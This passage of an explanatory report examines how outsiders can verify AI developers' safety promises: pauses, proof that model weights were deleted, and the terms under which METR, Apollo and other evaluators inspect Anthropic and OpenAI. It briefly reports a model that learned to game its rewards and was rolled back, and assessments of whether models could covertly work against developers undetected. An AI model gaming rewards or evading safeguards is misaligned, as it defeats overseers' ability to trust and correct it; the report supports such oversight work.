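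But a willing company can become unwilling once a halt gets expensive, and it could then end any access that depends on its goodwill. A contract could guarantee access for the whole halt and require the auditor to announce if access ends early, so that the public would find out if the company stopped cooperating.

An agreement among rival companies in one country falls between these cases. Anthropic distinguishes one company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed from pacing across the whole industry, which it wants to be "verifiable". Each company would need assurance that the others had stopped, especially now that Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause regardless of what others do. The companies would hesitate to show each other their code, so they would need an inspector they all trusted. But they would share a legal system that can compel testimony and punish false statements. They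 could start with records, random inspections and protected whistleblowers while work on the hardware continued.

### Permanent shutdown and proof of deletion

A halt can become permanent only if the developer deletes the weights or makes them impossible to use. The files are easy to copy, since a model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Besides the developer's own backups and cloud copies, an organisation that tests the model may have a copy too.

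Training also leaves behind many earlier states of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview by returning to a saved state from before the model had learned certain ways of gaming its rewards. Being able to go back was valuable for safety, but a developer that deleted only the final version of a model could quickly recreate it from a slightly earlier state. An order to delete a model therefore has to cover its saved states and any smaller models the developer trained to imitate it. If the developer has already let the public download the weights, it cannot recall them.

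The owner of a file can easily prove that it exists by producing it or by answering questions that only someone with the file could answer. Such answers can't prove that a file does not exist. Inspectors could search a thousand drives without finding the file, and there could still be a copy on a drive they haven't seen. If they find even one copy, though, that is enough to show that the developer lied.

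Inspectors can check more reliably whether a particular server still holds a model. If the server can store ten terabytes, the inspector sends it ten terabytes of random data, which can't be compressed, and then asks for pieces chosen at random. A server that had secretly kept a one-terabyte model would have room for only 90% of the data, so it would have a 10% chance of failing each request and about a 1 in 200 chance of passing fifty. The test works only if the inspector knows the server's true capacity and requires answers too quickly for the server to fetch missing pieces from elsewhere. Even then, a pass doesn't rule out a copy of the model on another server.

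How much a wider search should reduce suspicion depends on how complete the developer's list of storage is. Suppose an outsider starts with a 20% suspicion that the developer has kept a copy, and inspectors then search 95% of the listed storage and find nothing. If a hidden copy could only be on a listed machine, the suspicion falls to about 1%. If a hidden copy is as likely to be off the list as on it, the suspicion falls only to about 12%, and clearing the remaining machines would reduce it to 11%. Past a certain point, searching more of the listed storage adds very little, and inspectors should spend their time asking staff about storage that isn't listed.

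Encryption offers a better approach if the developer adopts it before training starts. The developer could store the weights only in encrypted form and divide the key among several independent holders. Destroying enough parts of the key would make every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies that nobody remembers. The chips still have to work with decrypted weights whenever the model runs, so inspectors would need assurance that nobody saved a decrypted copy. Secure hardware might one day provide that assurance, but a developer cannot create it afterwards for a model whose weights its staff have handled freely for two years.

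Deletion also causes little delay if the developer keeps its chips. In the earlier example, it could train a replacement in about 29 days. An outsider judging a promise of permanent shutdown should therefore give more weight to what happens to the chips than to deletion. Inspectors can confirm the number and location of the chips again every year, but they cannot do this for the absence of a file.

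## Who checks, and on what terms

Inspectors can count a developer's chips every year only if they have access. So far, developers have mostly decided who gets in, what they see and how long they stay. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced quite different terms for admitting outside evaluators.

### What an independent checker needs

An outsider who is to check a promise on the public's behalf needs:

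1. Access to the evidence that the company's own staff would use to answer the question, and to the staff themselves.
2. Expertise, with enough people and time to apply it.
3. Freedom to publish a finding that the company dislikes.
4. Secure funding, so that an unwelcome finding does not cost the checker its income.
5. A mandate that covers the promise itself.

Anthropic's own list is similar. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company wants evaluators to have expertise, independence, access that extends to training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The list does not include a mandate. Without one, an evaluator could do excellent work on whether a model deceives its users and never check whether the company's trustees have filled their board seats.

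Formal arrangements are recent. When METR published *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it had only piloted informal tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and others. It wrote that evaluators should have formal access commitments, but that it did not yet have any.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague.

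The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture (a model's design, as distinct from its weights). Clubic reports that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The team works separately from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, who cannot see its findings.

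Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published. The day before it, METR had proposed private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about any limits on its access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR has since promised to describe those limits in its report.

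Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. A favourable review from a first-tier evaluator is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

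METR's funding is fairly secure. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Its funders are individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

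Such ties could influence METR's judgement without any payment. The best evidence against this is METR's record: its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. But METR still depends on Anthropic for the information that makes its reports worth reading, and Anthropic could withdraw that access without affecting METR's funding.

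Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is much weaker on funding. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and Accenture is already the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. On the day the companies announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers, a condition Accenture plainly doesn't meet. Anthropic agrees that the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments, and says it is paying now because the work is urgent.

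### A published finding with hidden evidence

METR had already been studying Anthropic under an older agreement, and the results show the effect redaction can have. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

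Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under this agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it has over the embedded team. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

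Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

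That is a reasonable argument, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could reduce this problem by examining the evidence separately and publishing its own conclusion.

The report is still good evidence that METR can contradict Anthropic in public. It appeared on 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when an unwelcome finding could have been expensive for the company.

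### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length on his blog, thezvi:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run.
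- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's assessors can get model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring records if their evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their access to people is much more limited. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team and chooses which employees they may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property.

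If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would give an employee who wants to report something about a manager good reason to keep quiet.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

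Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information (an "attestation") or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits the report.

One argument for this rule is that employees can be mistaken. Sutskever's 2023 memo against Altman included second-hand claims that Sutskever had not checked. But if an engineer told Apollo that her team had agreed to ignore an alarm, there might be no record of the agreement. Apollo would then depend on OpenAI to confirm an allegation against OpenAI.

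Transluce has less freedom, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire works more like a contractor than an auditor. OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz takes Goodfire's refusal as a sign of good motives.

### Altman's pledge against the terms

In September, after Dario Amodei promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic, Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". An ordinary employee can approach colleagues without permission, read the company's internal messages and stay for years. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the staff messaging service.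 Interviews matter, she said, because employees "help you find your blind spots".

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

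The reply does not show that the programme's terms match the pledge, though it may well be right that the programme is a first step. Anthropic faced the same lack of standards a month earlier and still gave METR much broader access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
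|---|---|---|
| Access | Most internal systems, and staff encouraged to talk | Selected systems, with approved contacts and no Slack |
| Expertise | Strong on models, but only six people | Strong on models, with one topic for each assessor |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions | Varies; Apollo needs confirmation of what staff say |
| Funding | Donations | Donations for METR; Goodfire also serves OpenAI's researchers |
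| Mandate | Risks, incidents and practices | Specified questions about models and safeguards |

OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for independent assessments but contains less about access. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may well satisfy the accord, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. When a company cites a looser promise in place of a stricter one, it in effect loosens the stricter one without announcing the change.

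Altman set no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep his pledge. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and include access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions. METR and OpenAI have not yet agreed on the scope of another assessment. If the new terms include private interviews and access to internal messages, OpenAI will have moved towards what Altman described.

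### Who checks promises about control?

Anthropic seems to have intended a broad mandate. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators could assess how a company operates and "verify that it is keeping its safety commitments". METR's right to publish findings about Anthropic's practices would cover much of that mandate. If Anthropic announced another pause in reinforcement learning, six people with access to its systems could find out whether the runs had stopped.

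They are less well placed to check a handover. METR has no announced assignment to establish whether Anthropic's trustees can use their powers, or what the unpublished trust agreement lets stockholders do. Excluding legally privileged information matters little in a study of how a model behaves, but it would matter more here because a dispute between trustees and management would probably involve lawyers from the start.

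Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments at OpenAI covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can check whether OpenAI keeps the promises in its agreements with them. Not For Private Gain also assesses whether OpenAI keeps those promises, but from public information.

The gap reflects how the industry usually thinks about outside assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes "confirmation" as examining whether a developer's own assessments were sound. Those assessments cover what models can do and how well safeguards work, but not a trust's power to replace directors.

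A governance checker would need lawyers and accountants more than machine learning researchers. Each year it could report whether every trust-elected seat was filled, whether anyone had used an override, whether the safety committee had received the information it requested, and who had approved each restart after a pause. Most of the answers would be in contracts and meeting minutes. Few of them would help a competitor train a better model, so the company would have a much weaker case for redacting them.

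### Auditors in Gujarat

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the inspected party loses that choice. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have private auditors measure their pollution, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

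The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed about half the plants in a new system with several changes:

- A lottery determined which auditor visited each plant.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, not from the plant.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards, in what the researchers called back-checks.
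- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, a passed audit was almost useless as evidence that a plant complied. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne dust and soot), while back-checks put the true share at 59%. Out of every 100 plants, auditors therefore passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. An outsider who read that a plant had passed should have lowered her estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to about 56%.

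Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors.

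The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than a developer's good faith or the danger a model poses, which experts may judge differently. The method suits narrower questions, such as whether a training run stopped on the announced date.

AI developers could pay into a common fund, and a lottery could assign each of them an evaluator from a qualified pool. A second team could repeat some of the first team's work. METR already refuses payment, so fees are less of a problem in its case than they were in Gujarat. But a developer can still invite the evaluator it expects to be most lenient, or decline to invite a strict one back, and a lottery would prevent both. The main obstacle is that few organisations can do this work, and some of them already have close ties to a developer.

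### What bank examiners missed

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners work on site to notice dangerous decisions in time. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

An American bank examiner has legal powers that METR, which works under a contract, lacks. A bank has to produce its records, obstructing an examination can be a crime, and the regulator can order the bank to change its conduct. METR does have the advantage that it can publish its findings, while examiners must generally keep theirs confidential.

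Even with those powers, resident examiners have missed or mishandled serious problems. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 examiners on site from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, when its London traders lost more than $6 billion in 2012. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the trades out of its reports to the OCC, and that the examiners had failed to follow up when the bank's own documents showed repeated breaches of risk limits.

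To meet sales targets, Wells Fargo employees opened accounts without customers' permission. A 2017 review by the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found that OCC examiners had known as early as January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming the incentive scheme. The OCC did not fine the bank over these practices until September 2016.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors identified many of its weaknesses. When it collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems.

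JPMorgan's case suggests that an embedded team should be able to look for records itself, not just read what the company sends. The Wells Fargo and Silicon Valley Bank cases show that finding a problem doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. METR cannot order Anthropic to fix anything, so its findings matter only if the board, the trust, a regulator or the public acts on them. A public list of unresolved findings, with the date of each, would make inaction easier to see.

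The small size of outside teams is another difficulty. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with internal documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his concern. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers had six days on site at OpenAI and faced so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

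A team that stays for years has more time, but it may grow close to the people it inspects. Rotating some members each year would limit this, but the team would lose people who know where to look.

### Employees as a source

Employees can notice things that no outside inspector would think to ask about, but they also have the most to lose by reporting them. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then released former staff from those terms and said it had not taken back anyone's equity.

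California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers cannot punish these employees for reporting, on reasonable grounds, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, and cannot use a contract to prevent such reports. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made a report monthly updates on it.

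The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so it may protect an employee who reports a breach. That would include a broken promise to pause if the company had put the promise in its framework, but probably not a broken promise about the trustees' powers that appeared only in a private agreement. Many employees who might notice a broken governance promise, such as lawyers or finance managers, are outside the group the law protects, although other whistleblower laws may cover them.

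SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues with the authority to investigate, but it does not list journalists or outside evaluators. That omission could matter in cases like OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026.

The three had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations involved. Mowshowitz reports that the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, but does not judge whether they were justified.

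The researchers have since said they fear that OpenAI is retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access, and nobody had a good answer.

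Both accounts could be true, since employees might break a confidentiality rule at a company that is also narrowing outsiders' access. The public doesn't know what the researchers shared, with whom, or whether their job permitted it, so outsiders can't judge the dismissals. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, but colleagues who saw people lose their jobs after working with evaluators may now be more careful about what they tell future evaluators.

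A company could reduce that fear by agreeing in advance what information staff may give an evaluator and promising not to punish staff who stay within those limits. A legislature could go further by allowing approved evaluators to also receive protected reports.

### From invitation to duty

All these evaluators have access because a company invited them. The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is an early attempt to set a common expectation. It has four layers of oversight: a company's internal controls, an external auditor or evaluator, a committee of the board, and a person Trump said he would name to oversee the accord.

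The layers could reinforce each other: an auditor who found that a training pause had not happened could tell the board committee, and if the committee did nothing, the government's overseer could ask why. But the accord is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court. A company could choose a friendly auditor, limit the audit to a few models and still claim to have kept its word. OpenAI can similarly cite the accord to support terms that fall short of Altman's pledge.

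Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making audits mandatory from 2028. A developer that dislikes the findings cannot end a mandatory audit, which removes the main weakness of METR's position at Anthropic. How much the audits reveal will depend on who selects and pays the auditors, whether the public can read the results, and whether anyone repeats a sample of the work. Gujarat also required its plants to undergo audits, and most plants that passed under the old system were breaking the limit.

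The scope of an audit matters as much as its independence. If auditors check a developer only against its own published safety framework, they will not examine a handover clause in a trust agreement.
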